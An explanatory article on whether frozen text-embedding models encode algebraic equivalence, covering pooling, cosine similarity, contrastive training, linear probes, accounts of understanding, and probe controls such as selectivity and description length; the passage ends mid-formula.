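# Do embedding models understand algebra? What a successful probe shows and what it does not

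## Frozen encoders, probes and algebraic labels

A text encoder, or embedding model, is a neural network that turns a piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers called the text's embedding. For a given encoder, the list normally has the same length whether the text is one word or a page. A computer can therefore compare two texts by comparing their vectors, which takes little enough computation to do millions of times. Search engines use encoders to find documents that match a query, and so do chatbots that look things up before they answer. Mathematicians have begun to search their literature this way. *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?* (Ye, Rao and colleagues, 2026) cites a search system that covers 9 million theorems.

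An encoder produces a vector for an equation just as it does for an English sentence. To test whether the vector contains algebraic information, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from the vector alone. The label might be whether two expressions are equal, or whether one algebraic law implies another. A high probe score does not by itself establish that the encoder understands algebra.

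### From a string to one vector

An encoder first cuts the string into tokens, short chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. The string 2(x+3) might become six tokens, one for each character. Each token gets a starting vector, which the network updates through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, so the vector at the 3 can depend on the brackets around it and the 2 in front of them. Qwen3-Embedding, a family of encoders from Alibaba, has 28 layers in its smallest version and 36 in the two larger ones (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Qwen3 Embedding*).

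The last layer still holds one vector per token. Pooling is the step that reduces them to a single vector for the whole text. *Sentence-BERT* (2019), an early design, tried three ways of doing it: keep only the vector of a special marker token, average all the vectors, or take the largest value in each coordinate. Its default was the average, or mean pooling:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j$$

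where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the vectors of the $n$ tokens. The Qwen3 encoders instead add an end marker to the text and keep that marker's vector from the last layer. In those models a token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the marker at the end is the one position with access to everything. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) removes the restriction, so that every token draws on both its left and its right context, and then averages.

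Averaging can lose information. Two tokens at (0, 1) and (2, 1) have the mean (1, 1), and so do two tokens at (1, 0) and (1, 2). In *Why Mean Pooling Works*, Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026) measured how often this sort of collision happens, with a score that runs from 0 (no loss) to 1. Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, the older language model BERT averaged 0.396, while GTE-base, an encoder built from BERT, averaged 0.018. Most of the other encoders compared also scored lower than the models they were built from, though one scored higher. So the loss is usually small for ordinary prose, but the result does not show whether it is also small for short formulas that differ by one bracket.

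The leading encoders listed in a leaderboard in The Decoder's *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model* produce final vectors of between 1,024 and 5,376 numbers. Even six characters of algebra become a vector of that length, which leaves plenty of room to record what the string looked like.

### Cosine similarity and contrastive training

The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

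$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For $u = (3,4)$ and $v = (4,3)$ it is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling $v$ does not change the value, because cosine similarity does not depend on length.

A network that has only learned to predict words need not place related texts close together. Contrastive training teaches it to, by pulling the embeddings of paired texts together and pushing those of unrelated texts apart; *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes this as the dominant recipe for modern encoders. Zhang and colleagues give the loss that training tries to reduce:

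$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s(q_i,\,d_i^+)/\tau}}{Z_i}$$

Here $q_i$ is a query, $d_i^+$ is a document that matches it, $s$ is cosine similarity, and $\tau$ (the temperature) is a small number that magnifies differences in similarity. $Z_i$ sums the same exponential over the true pair and a set of wrong pairs. If $\tau$ is 0.1, the true pair has similarity 0.8, and the only wrong pair has similarity 0.6, the fraction is about 0.88 and the loss about 0.13. If the wrong pair's similarity drops to 0.3, the loss falls below 0.01. The formula compares only pooled vectors, but as *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) points out, the corrections it generates flow back through every token that contributed to those vectors, so contrastive training changes the whole network.

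Which texts an encoder places close together therefore depends heavily on which texts the developers paired. For the Qwen3 encoders, Zhang and colleagues had a larger language model write about 150 million pairs, covering search, translation, classification and sentence similarity. Algebraic equivalence is not one of those categories. The encoder might still place 2(x+3) near 2x+6 as a by-product of other training, but the loss rewards this only if such pairs appear in the data. Developers can also include mathematical pairs deliberately. Ye and colleagues trained encoders on pairs in which one text states a theorem in English and the other states it in Lean, a formal language for proofs that a computer can check.

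Cosine similarity also has a technical weakness. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) showed that some ways of learning embeddings fix the dot products $u \cdot v$ but leave the cosines arbitrary. A training loss that uses cosine directly, as the Qwen3 loss does, gives more reason to trust it.

### The linear probe

A linear probe is about the simplest classifier there is. It has a weight vector $w$, with one weight for each coordinate of the embedding, and a single number $b$, the bias. For an embedding $h$ it computes

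$$\text{score}(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

and predicts "yes" if the score is above a threshold, normally zero, and "no" otherwise. Geometrically, the probe is a flat boundary through the space of embeddings, with the yes cases on one side. The most common version is logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability; a score of zero corresponds to one half.

The procedure hardly varies. The researcher freezes the encoder's weights and runs every text through it once to get the embeddings. Some of the labelled examples are used to adjust $w$ and $b$ until the predictions fit, and the rest are used for testing. *GREPO* (2026), a benchmark for locating bugs in software, is typical. It samples 20,000 items from each code repository and trains a single linear layer on 80% of the data, keeping 20% for testing.

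The test set is essential because embeddings have so many coordinates. With 1,024 coordinates, a linear probe can fit any assignment of yes and no to 1,025 training examples, even a random one, barring coincidences in how the points lie. Perfect accuracy on a small training set is therefore no evidence that the embedding contains information about the label. If the probe beats chance on unseen examples, the label is *decodable* from the embedding by a linear probe.

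According to Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, the first studies of this kind date from 2015 and looked for grammatical and other properties in the vectors of single words. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the same idea for image networks. They compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many places in a network without disturbing it. They also noted that training a linear probe is a convex problem, so any local optimum is also the best overall. On images of handwritten digits, they found that a probe's error fell from 8% to 2% when it read the layers of an untrained network. A probe can therefore score well using features that were not learned, which is one reason probe studies need baselines and controls.

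*GREPO* states the usual inference that if a linear classifier predicts the labels, the embeddings "must encode" the corresponding information in an accessible form. This is close to true by definition if "encode" just means "decodable". But the word tends to imply more than that, and even in this narrow sense, a successful probe doesn't show what the rest of the vector represents.

Naser Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, gives a striking example from outside mathematics. The study trained linear probes on eleven frozen encoders to tell positive from negative film reviews, with 4,000 sentences for training and 872 for testing. On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 encoder the probe was right 91.3% of the time. Yet in the same space, two reviews of the same sentiment were on average only 0.029 more similar by cosine than two reviews of opposite sentiment. The explanation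 is simple enough. The direction that separates the two sentiments accounts for 4.3% of the variation among the embeddings. A probe can put all its weight on that direction, whereas cosine similarity counts every coordinate and the other 95% drowns it out. (As Naser Moghadasi cautions, a small average gap does not by itself rule out good rankings of nearest neighbours.)

The same could hold for algebra. A probe might detect equivalence well in a space where equivalent expressions lie no closer together than others, so a claim that a model represents equivalence must specify the measure used. According to *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026), the standard MTEB benchmark for encoders trains a logistic regression to classify single texts but uses cosine similarity, without a probe, to judge whether two texts belong together.

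### Three kinds of model to probe

Belinkov describes probing with an original model $f$ and a probe $g$. The probe takes as input the vector $f_l(x)$, the output of the model's layer $l$ for the input $x$. Because $f$ and $g$ are trained separately, $g$ may pick up information that $f$ never uses. The kind of model $f$ is determines how far researchers can check this.

A text encoder's only native output is a vector. It doesn't answer algebra questions, so there are no encoder answers to compare with the probe's. The closest thing it has to behaviour is the ranking of texts by the cosine similarity of their vectors.

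A generative language model, the kind used in chatbots, writes text one token at a time. A researcher can give it a sum, read the vectors at one of its inner layers, and see what answer it writes. The researcher can then investigate whether the information a probe finds in those vectors is related to the answer.

Researchers also train small networks from scratch on a single algebraic task, such as adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by a third. Because these networks are small, researchers can sometimes work out from the weights which algorithm a network follows. How much these findings apply to a large model with general training is a separate question.

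The boundary between language models and encoders is not perfectly sharp. *GEM* (2026), for example, is a single model that writes a response and then outputs an embedding at a special marker after it. Still, a result about a language model's inner layer does not automatically apply to an encoder, even one initialized from that same model, because contrastive training has changed the encoder's weights.

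An intervention is a change made to a model's internal vector to see whether the output changes. If removing the direction that a probe uses doesn't change the model's answers, those answers did not depend on that direction.

### What an algebraic label is

An algebraic label is one that the rules of algebra determine, regardless of how the expressions look. For example, 2(x+3) and 2x+6 are equivalent because multiplying out the bracket turns one into the other. The expressions 2(x+3) and 2x+3 are not equivalent, since the second is 3 less than the first for every value of x. Yet the non-equivalent pair is closer as strings, because deleting two brackets turns 2(x+3) into 2x+3, while getting to 2x+6 also requires changing the final digit.

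A label like this belongs to a pair, so the researcher has to decide how to present two expressions to one probe. A linear probe cannot learn the label if each expression is embedded separately and the two vectors, $u$ and $v$, are joined end to end. Its score is then $w_1 \cdot u + w_2 \cdot v + b$, which has one term for each expression and none that relates them. Suppose the probe correctly gives positive scores to 2(x+3) with 2x+6, and to 5(x+1) with 5x+5. If the partners are swapped, the same four terms appear, so the two wrong pairs have the same total score as the two right ones, and at least one wrong pair also gets a positive score. *Sentence-BERT* avoids this problem by also giving its classifier the coordinate-by-coordinate difference $|u - v|$. The researcher can also embed the whole equation, 2(x+3) = 2x+6, as a single string, so that the encoder's own layers combine the two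 expressions.

Suppose a researcher has a few thousand such pairs, each matching an expression of the form a(x+b) with one of the form ax+c, and a linear probe sorts unseen pairs almost perfectly. The encoder's layers may multiply a by b and compare the result with c, but the probe could succeed without this if the researcher made every false pair using the common student mistake of not multiplying the second term, as in matching 2(x+3) with 2x+3. Then c equals b in every false pair and, as long as a is at least 2 and b is not zero, in none of the true ones. The probe can therefore sort the pairs perfectly by checking whether the same number appears on both sides, which only requires the encoder to preserve the digits.

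## What understanding algebra could mean for an encoder

A researcher who saw only that probe's perfect score might report that "the encoder encodes algebra". The sentence could mean any of four things:

- Decodability: a probe can predict an algebraic label from the vector.
- Geometry: the distances between vectors themselves follow algebraic equivalence, so that 2(x+3) lies closer to 2x+6 than to 2x+3.
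- Transfer: the prediction also holds for algebra unlike the training data.
- Use: the model's own output depends on the structure that the researcher found.

The claims get stronger down the list, and none of them follows from the one above it.

### From decodability to use

Decodability is the easiest to establish, since the probe only has to beat chance on unseen examples. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a strong assumption behind some probing work, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it from the model's embeddings. Under that assumption, the encoder in the digit-matching example represents equivalence, even though preserving the digits in the string would be enough for the probe to succeed.

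Geometry should be measured without a trained classifier, by comparing the embedding similarity of equivalent pairs with that of non-equivalent pairs that look equally alike. *DirectProbe* (2021) argues for this kind of direct measurement because a probe's score depends partly on the choice of classifier, its starting weights and how it is trained. The film-review study showed that a probe can decode a label that cosine similarity hardly reflects.

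In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) found a similar gap for equivalence in GPT-2-XL and BERT-large, two older language models. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are equivalent. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" are not, because she may not know that Gagarin was that person. A probe told such pairs apart with 100% accuracy, yet equivalent pairs were not significantly closer by cosine similarity (p = 0.64 for GPT-2-XL, where 0.05 is the usual threshold). Wu and colleagues note that the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove there is none. The probe was also using a shortcut, since verbs like "want" always went with the non-equivalent label. When every sentence contained one verb like "want" and one like "speak", accuracy was about 50%.

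Suppose the encoder places equivalent expressions together in every pair the researcher tries, but all of those pairs come from multiplying out brackets. This would not show that it also places sin²x + cos²x and 1 together, because they are equal by a different rule. A researcher can test for transfer with a structural split, which keeps whole algebraic families out of training. The test is weak if the held-out examples are too similar to the training examples. Wu and colleagues tested a probe on verbs it had not seen, but the verbs that make a pair non-equivalent all describe mental attitudes and so have similar vectors, which lets a probe extrapolate from one to another. Training on expressions in x and testing on expressions in y would be a similarly weak test of algebra.

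Even a structure that transfers perfectly might have no effect on what the model does, so researchers must intervene to show that it has one. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a medical example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. The model read a description of a pregnant patient and had to suggest one more symptom to ask about. Its top answer was visual disturbances, a sign of the serious pregnancy complication preeclampsia. When researchers suppressed an internal feature for preeclampsia, the top answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. An unchanged answer would have been harder to interpret, because other parts of a network can make up for the suppressed one. In GPT-2 Small, for instance, when researchers suppress one component that copies a name into the output, backup components in later layers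 compensate.

### Use by what?

A stand-alone encoder outputs a vector, so it has no answer that could change. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, provides a framework for stating this problem. She divides a system into an upstream part, which turns an input $s$ into a vector $h(s)$, and a downstream part, which turns the vector into an output for some task. The vectors represent a property if they carry information about it, if the system uses that information to perform the task, and if the vectors can in principle misrepresent the property. Harding treats these three conditions as building blocks for a theory rather than as a strict definition.

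The requirement of misrepresentation is meant to explain errors. Suppose a chatbot accepts 2(x+3) = 2x+3, and a researcher finds that its internal vector marks the two sides as equivalent. If changing the vector to mark them as different also corrects the answer, the researcher has explained the mistake. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects this requirement and observes that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support robust success on a particular task. He also objects to tying representation to a task, because the resulting explanations are less general.

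For a frozen encoder, though, the tie to a task seems hard to avoid, because whether anything uses the algebraic content of its vectors depends on what someone connects to the encoder. If a search engine ranks expressions by cosine similarity, the ranking is the downstream part. The researcher can remove the direction associated with equivalence and see whether 2x+6 drops in the results for 2(x+3). If that direction accounts for only a few per cent of the variation, as the sentiment direction did, the ranking may barely change. The probe doesn't count as a downstream use, since the researcher added it to take a measurement.

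### Four accounts of understanding

None of the four claims mentions understanding, and researchers disagree about what else understanding would require. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, surveyed the dispute over whether language models understand language in any humanlike sense. According to *Understanding Understanding* (2024), they did not define understanding themselves and concluded that the field needs to define different modes of it. Four accounts of understanding are particularly relevant to encoders.

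Wu and colleagues use an inferentialist definition, on which the meaning of an expression lies in its relations to other expressions. A model understands a language if it produces representations from which a second procedure can work out relations such as equivalence. The definition comes from Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They were responding to an argument by Bender and Koller that a learner who sees only program code can never learn what the code computes. One reply was that code often contains tests asserting that two expressions are equal, which give indirect evidence about meaning. Merrill and colleagues idealised these tests as an oracle, a device that correctly answers any question of the form "do these two expressions have the same value?" For a language in which an expression's value never depends on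 its surroundings, their definition comes to

$$[\![e]\!] = [\![e']\!] \iff \delta(\mu(e),\mu(e')) = 1$$

where $[\![e]\!]$ is the value of the expression $e$. The procedure $\mu$ may consult the oracle and turns each expression into a representation. The procedure $\delta$ sees only the two representations and outputs 1 if it judges the expressions equivalent.

This definition is easy to test because an encoder can meet it without holding a conversation or having experiences. Wu and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style model from scratch on true equations between logical formulas, such as (T∧F) = (F∨F), where T is true, F is false, ∧ is "and" and ∨ is "or". They then froze the model and trained a probe to predict whether two new formulas had the same truth value. The probe was right 98.8% of the time, compared with 49.4% for a probe on the same network with random weights. When they changed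 the language so that a negation could reverse the meaning of symbols elsewhere in the formula, accuracy fell to 66.4%.

On the functional view, reliable performance across new cases is enough for understanding. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes functional understanding as roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, and separates it from human-like, embodied understanding. The view is well suited to mathematics, where teachers judge students in much the same way and anyone can generate fresh problems with known answers. The classic counterexample is a table that lists a correct response to every input. But *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) emphasises that nobody could operate such a table, because it grows exponentially with the length of the input. A table covering ten-character strings from a set of 15 symbols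 would need about 577 billion entries.

A shortcut that works on most test cases is a more realistic worry. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, suggests that knowing something often means having an algorithm for a whole family of questions, and points out that one question belongs to many families. "Is 432,150 composite?" is an instance of deciding whether a large number is composite, which people find very hard, and also of deciding whether a large number ending in 0 is composite, which is trivial. A correct answer doesn't show which of these problems the person can solve.

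Queloz and Beckmann raise a related objection. A doctor with an unusual case cannot rely on a model's 95% benchmark score, because shortcuts could have produced it. She also can't look up how the model did on similar cases, since she doesn't yet know which cases are similar. The objection is weaker in algebra, where the rules are known and the experimenter can vary exactly the features that matter. But it still applies to any test that doesn't vary them, so supporting the functional view requires evidence of transfer, and accuracy on more pairs of the same kind adds little.

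Mechanistic accounts of understanding require the model to perform the right computation internally. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) distinguish three levels in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. In conceptual understanding, the model has a single internal feature that unifies the many ways a thing can appear. In state-of-the-world understanding, it links features into facts and can update them. In principled understanding, a compact procedure replaces a list of memorised facts; their main example is a small network that learned to add numbers around a circle. Their later paper gives a general criterion: the model needs internal machinery that is sound for the task, activates reliably, and controls the output.

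Beckmann and Queloz also discuss an analogy that shows why they don't think decodability is enough. A climate model may contain no variable for jet streams, but a suitable classifier could recover them from its state, and nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. A sceptic made the same point about Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. Linear probes at first failed to recover the board from its internal vectors, while more complex probes did so with an error rate as low as 1.7%. Linear probes succeeded once researchers relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Beckmann and Queloz take this to weaken the analogy. It does suggest a simpler encoding, but a second successful probe is still only evidence of decodability. More direct evidence that the model uses the encoded board is that altering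 its internal record of a square can make its chosen move less likely.

If two encoders gave identical outputs on every possible expression but only one used a sound procedure, they would be equivalent on the functional view but not on the mechanistic one. In practice, nobody can test every expression. Knowing the procedure helps predict how an encoder will handle the untested ones, which is useful even to someone who cares only about performance.

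Others hold that understanding includes giving reasons and correcting errors. *Understanding Understanding* proposes to assess it through a system's answers to questions together with its explanations. An encoder fails this test because it outputs only a vector. Someone who has wrongly equated 2(x+3) with 2x+3 can try x = 1, get 8 and 5, and withdraw the claim, while the encoder keeps returning the same vector for 2(x+3). On this account, the encoder does not understand algebra, whatever a probe finds.

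That may be right about the everyday word, but some knowledge doesn't come with reasons. Aaronson gives the example of a four-year-old who cannot state that addition is commutative but would not expect a stack of books to get taller when shuffled. Queloz and Beckmann argue that a good explanation from a language model, unlike one from a person, is not a reliable sign of the other abilities that usually go with it. Requiring reasons also leads to the same verdict for every encoder, so it cannot help decide whether one encoder captures more algebra than another.

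### When the probe does all the algebra

The inferentialist account fits probing more closely than the others do. Wu and colleagues describe pretraining followed by probing as an intuitive instantiation of $\mu$ and $\delta$. The frozen encoder is $\mu$ and the probe is $\delta$. But the definition doesn't limit how much of the computation $\delta$ performs.

Suppose an encoder has learned nothing and only writes the code number of each character into successive coordinates, filling the rest with zeros. Let $\delta$ be a computer algebra program that reads the characters back, multiplies out all the brackets, collects like terms and compares the results. Then $\delta$ is right for any two polynomials short enough to fit, so under a literal reading of the definition, the encoder understands polynomial algebra up to that length.

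*Designing and Interpreting Probes* raises this worry: "Or did my probe just learn the task itself?" Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) report in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* that many studies make the same criticism of probing tests for grammar.

Merrill and colleagues did include a partial safeguard. Only $\mu$ may consult the oracle, and the same $\mu$ and $\delta$ must work for every language in a given class. If + means addition in one language and multiplication in another, $\delta$ cannot determine which applies unless $\mu$ passes that information on, though $\delta$ could still do all the calculating afterwards. The safeguard disappears in ordinary algebra, where the meaning of + is fixed and a programmer can build it into $\delta$. Training a probe on labelled pairs, as Wu and colleagues did with a million of them, also weakens the safeguard,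 because each label is in effect an answer from the oracle.

They were aware of the problem, which is why they also tried the probe on a network with random weights. The probe was bilinear, which means that it computes

$$\text{score}(u,v) = u^\top W v + b$$

by multiplying every coordinate of $u$ by every coordinate of $v$, weighting each product and adding them up. Unlike a linear probe on two vectors joined end to end, it can relate the two expressions. Its failure on the random network is evidence that it was not doing the logic unaided.

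Their other model, trained to fill in masked symbols, shows how much the choice of $\delta$ can matter. The bilinear probe scored 50.4% on its vectors, which is chance. A probe that could also weigh token positions reached 66.7%, and further linear layers raised this to 88.5%. When the researchers instead had the model itself fill in a truth value, a slightly different task because it involves one formula instead of two, it was right 95.4% of the time. So a failed probe doesn't show that a model lacks an ability, and we can't apply the definition to this model until someone specifies which procedures may serve as $\delta$.

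A similar problem arises for physical objects. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) recounts that Putnam and Searle each argued that very many physical systems implement very many computations, perhaps all of them. Aaronson illustrates the argument with a waterfall in which each of $n$ starting states leads to a different end state. We can number the starting states from 1 to $n$, choose any one-to-one rule on those numbers, and label each end state with the rule's answer for its starting state. Under that labelling, the waterfall computes the rule, even if the rule encodes chess moves.

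Aaronson replies that to play chess this way, someone would have to convert each position into a state of the waterfall and convert the end state back into a move. The conversion would almost certainly have to solve the chess problem itself. He conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that needs similar time and memory. Similarly, the algebra program attached to the character-copying encoder would do just as well with the original strings.

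### Restricting the probe

One repair is to let $\delta$ only check whether two representations are identical, so that all the algebra happens in $\mu$. Merrill and colleagues use this $\delta$ in a proof about languages whose expressions have fixed values. Their $\mu$ goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, queries the oracle about each, and returns the position of the first one that is equivalent to the input. Since 2(x+3) and 2x+6 have the same first equivalent string, they get the same number. Such a shared representative is called a canonical form.

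Exact equality is too strict for a trained encoder, so a natural relaxation is to count two expressions as equivalent when the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds a threshold. This turns the definition into the geometry claim. Equality and cosine similarity both give the same result in either order, but one law can imply another without the reverse being true, so $\delta$ must be able to treat its two inputs differently to detect implication.

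No $\delta$ allows an ordinary encoder to succeed on all of algebra. An embedding of 1,024 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has at most $2^{16384}$ possible values, but there are infinitely many polynomials, so two non-equivalent expressions $e$ and $e'$ must share a vector. Then $\delta$ gets the same input for $(e,e)$ and $(e,e')$, though it should output 1 for the first and 0 for the second. A claim that an encoder understands algebra therefore has to specify which expressions it covers.

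A more flexible repair applies Aaronson's reasoning to probes. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) restates his requirement as a demand that the supposed equivalence hold in a model of computation that cannot itself solve the problem. For an encoder, this means choosing a class $D$ of permitted probes that are too weak to do the algebra from the raw string. If $\mu_0$ is the character-copying encoder and acc is accuracy on unseen pairs, the condition is

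$$\max_{\delta \in D}\,\text{acc}(\delta,\mu) \;>\; \max_{\delta \in D}\,\text{acc}(\delta,\mu_0)$$

If $D$ includes a full algebra program, the right-hand side is 100%, so no encoder can exceed it. If $D$ contains only the check for identical vectors, the character-copying encoder fails on every equivalent pair whose two strings differ, while an encoder that computes canonical forms gets every pair right.

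The condition measures how accessible the answer is. The string 2(x+3) already determines which expressions it is equivalent to, so the encoder adds no information about equivalence (information theory makes this precise). But two questions can have the same content and differ greatly in difficulty. Aaronson quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's example that most people can check that 43 × 37 = 1591, but far fewer can readily find the prime factors of 1591. An encoder could similarly make equivalence easier to detect if it turned a calculation into a comparison that a weak probe can make.

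The definition does not pick out a single correct $D$, so a claim about an encoder has to specify which probes are allowed. Limiting the form of the probes is not enough, because a probe that cannot multiply might still memorise expansions. There are only 81 expressions of the form a(x+b) in which a and b are whole numbers from 1 to 9. A probe with enough adjustable weights could store the expansion of each during training, and then recognise 2(x+3) when it appears in a test pair as (3+x)2, even if that string was not in the training data.

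## What a probe's accuracy shows, and the controls it needs

If a probe has memorised the expansions of those 81 expressions, its high score comes mostly from the probe, not the encoder. Researchers use several controls to separate the two contributions, because almost any encoder, even one with random weights, preserves all the information that determines an algebraic label.

### The string already contains the answer

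Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the amount by which knowing a vector reduces uncertainty about a label. For a label $T$ and a vector $R$ it is

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known. If half the equations in a dataset are true, $H(T)$ is 1 bit. If the vector settles which ones are true, nothing remains and the mutual information is also 1 bit.

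The data-processing inequality states that no calculation on a piece of data can add information about something else. Let $S$ be the string and $f$ the encoder. If $f$ never gives two strings the same vector, there is an inverse, $f^{-1}$, that recovers the string from the vector. Encoding and recovering are both calculations, so

$$I(T;S) \;\ge\; I(T;f(S)) \;\ge\; I(T;f^{-1}(f(S))) = I(T;S)$$

The two ends are the same, so all the terms are equal, and the vector contains exactly as much information about the label as the string does. Pimentel and colleagues proved this for the language model BERT and for grammatical labels, where a sentence may leave some doubt about the right label. The rules of algebra leave no doubt that 2(x+3) = 2x+6 is true, so the string contains the full 1 bit, and so does the vector from any encoder that gives different strings different vectors.

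The argument holds even for untrained embeddings. Pimentel and colleagues point out that if every embedding were drawn at random from a normal distribution, the chance of two being identical would be zero. Suppose a researcher gives each equation in a dataset such a vector. Because no two vectors are the same, they contain all the information about which equations are true, but the only way to extract it is to look up each vector in a table. A probe trained on some of the equations would do no better than chance on the rest.

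Real encoders can give different strings the same vector. For example, an encoder that averaged the tokens' starting vectors and ignored their order would give 2(x+3) and 3(x+2) the same vector, because they contain the same six characters. For a dataset of a few thousand equations, the researcher can check whether any two vectors are identical.

Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex. A probe $q$ gives a lower bound on the information,

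$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

where $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average loss in bits, and a better probe brings the bound closer to the true value. This is good advice for estimating the amount of information. For an algebraic label, though, we know that amount without running an experiment. What we don't know is how easily the label can be extracted: by what kind of probe, and from how many examples. Pimentel and colleagues also concluded that future work should focus on ease of extraction, which they did not try to define.

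Their own experiments illustrate the difference. A word can be identified from its BERT vector in a sentence, so in theory that vector contains at least as much information about the word's part of speech as a fixed vector for the word. Yet in Basque, the probe's remaining uncertainty about part of speech was 0.36 bits with BERT's vectors and 0.29 bits with fixed ones. In six of the eleven languages tested, the estimated information was no higher for BERT's vectors than for the fixed ones. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set.

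In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit the probing studies of 2016 to 2019 with cataloguing a wide range of information in neural networks, but caution researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from its presence. The presence of information about an algebraic label supports almost no conclusion on its own.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by memorising. Their real task was to predict a word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the vector that the language model ELMo gives it in a sentence. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. "Love" might become a preposition in every sentence. Since no rule of grammar predicts these tags, a probe can get them right only by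 recognising the word and remembering its tag. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on both tasks and subtracts:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Its extra 0.1 points on the real task could easily have come from its greater capacity to memorise. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a popular way to keep probes from overfitting, did not reliably raise selectivity.

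Here is how the same control might work in algebra, with invented numbers. A researcher combines 200 laws into 20,000 pairs and trains probes to predict whether the first law implies the second. For the control, she tosses a coin for each law and gives the result as the label to every pair that starts with that law. A linear probe scores 88% on the real labels and 60% on the control, so its selectivity is 28. A larger probe scores 91% and 90%, so its selectivity is 1. The larger probe can evidently remember something about each of the 200 laws, and its 91% may owe a lot to remembering which laws imply many others. (The next section reports how well a predictor does when it sees only one of the two laws.)

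Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised its answers, but not that it did. Pimentel and colleagues also object that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, which returns a word's tag from the training data, or the most common tag if the word is new. Selecting for high selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memory is a legitimate part of knowing a language.

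Control accuracy also depends on the vectors. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, gave a logistic-regression probe a control task of this kind. It scored 48.75% with vectors from the language model GPT-2 and 35.76% with vectors from GPT-2 after its weights were randomly reset. If the control measured only the probe, the two scores should have been about the same. A difference in selectivity between two encoders may therefore mean only that one of them makes individual words easier to recognise.

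A more basic problem arises in algebra. Hewitt and Liang's probes could learn random tags because words recur, so a probe that met "love" in training would meet it again in testing. As they note, the best possible control accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus chance on the others. But a computer-generated algebra dataset often contains each equation only once. If the researcher replaces its labels with coin tosses, the label $y$ of a test equation is unrelated to anything in the training data. Whatever the probe's prediction $\hat{y}$, its chance of being right is

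$$P(\hat{y}=y) = \tfrac{1}{2}P(\hat{y}=1) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\hat{y}=0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

This formula does not include the size of the probe. A linear probe and a very large neural network that both score 96% on the real labels have the same selectivity, 46, so selectivity adds no information beyond accuracy. Belinkov makes a related point in his survey, that control tasks suit labels for words and it is less clear how to apply them to labels for whole sentences.

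The researcher can make the control useful again, to some extent, by assigning the random labels to something that recurs. For the expressions a(x+b), she could toss a coin once for each of the 81 choices of a and b and give the resulting label to every way of writing that expression. A probe that does well on this control can recognise (3+x)2 as 2(x+3) and recall the label it stored, which is the ability she was worried about. But she has to think of each kind of memorising in advance to test for it.

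### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort needed to reach a given accuracy. Suppose Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If she ignores the vectors, she needs $n \log_2 K$ bits to send $n$ labels from $K$ classes. If they both had a trained probe that assigns probability $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ to the correct label $y_i$, sending that label would take only $-\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$ bits. But Bob does not have the probe, so the bits needed to convey it count too.

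The online version of the code avoids sending the probe. Alice sends a few labels at the full price, and both of them train the same probe on those labels. She uses this probe to encode the next block, they both retrain on everything sent so far, and they continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

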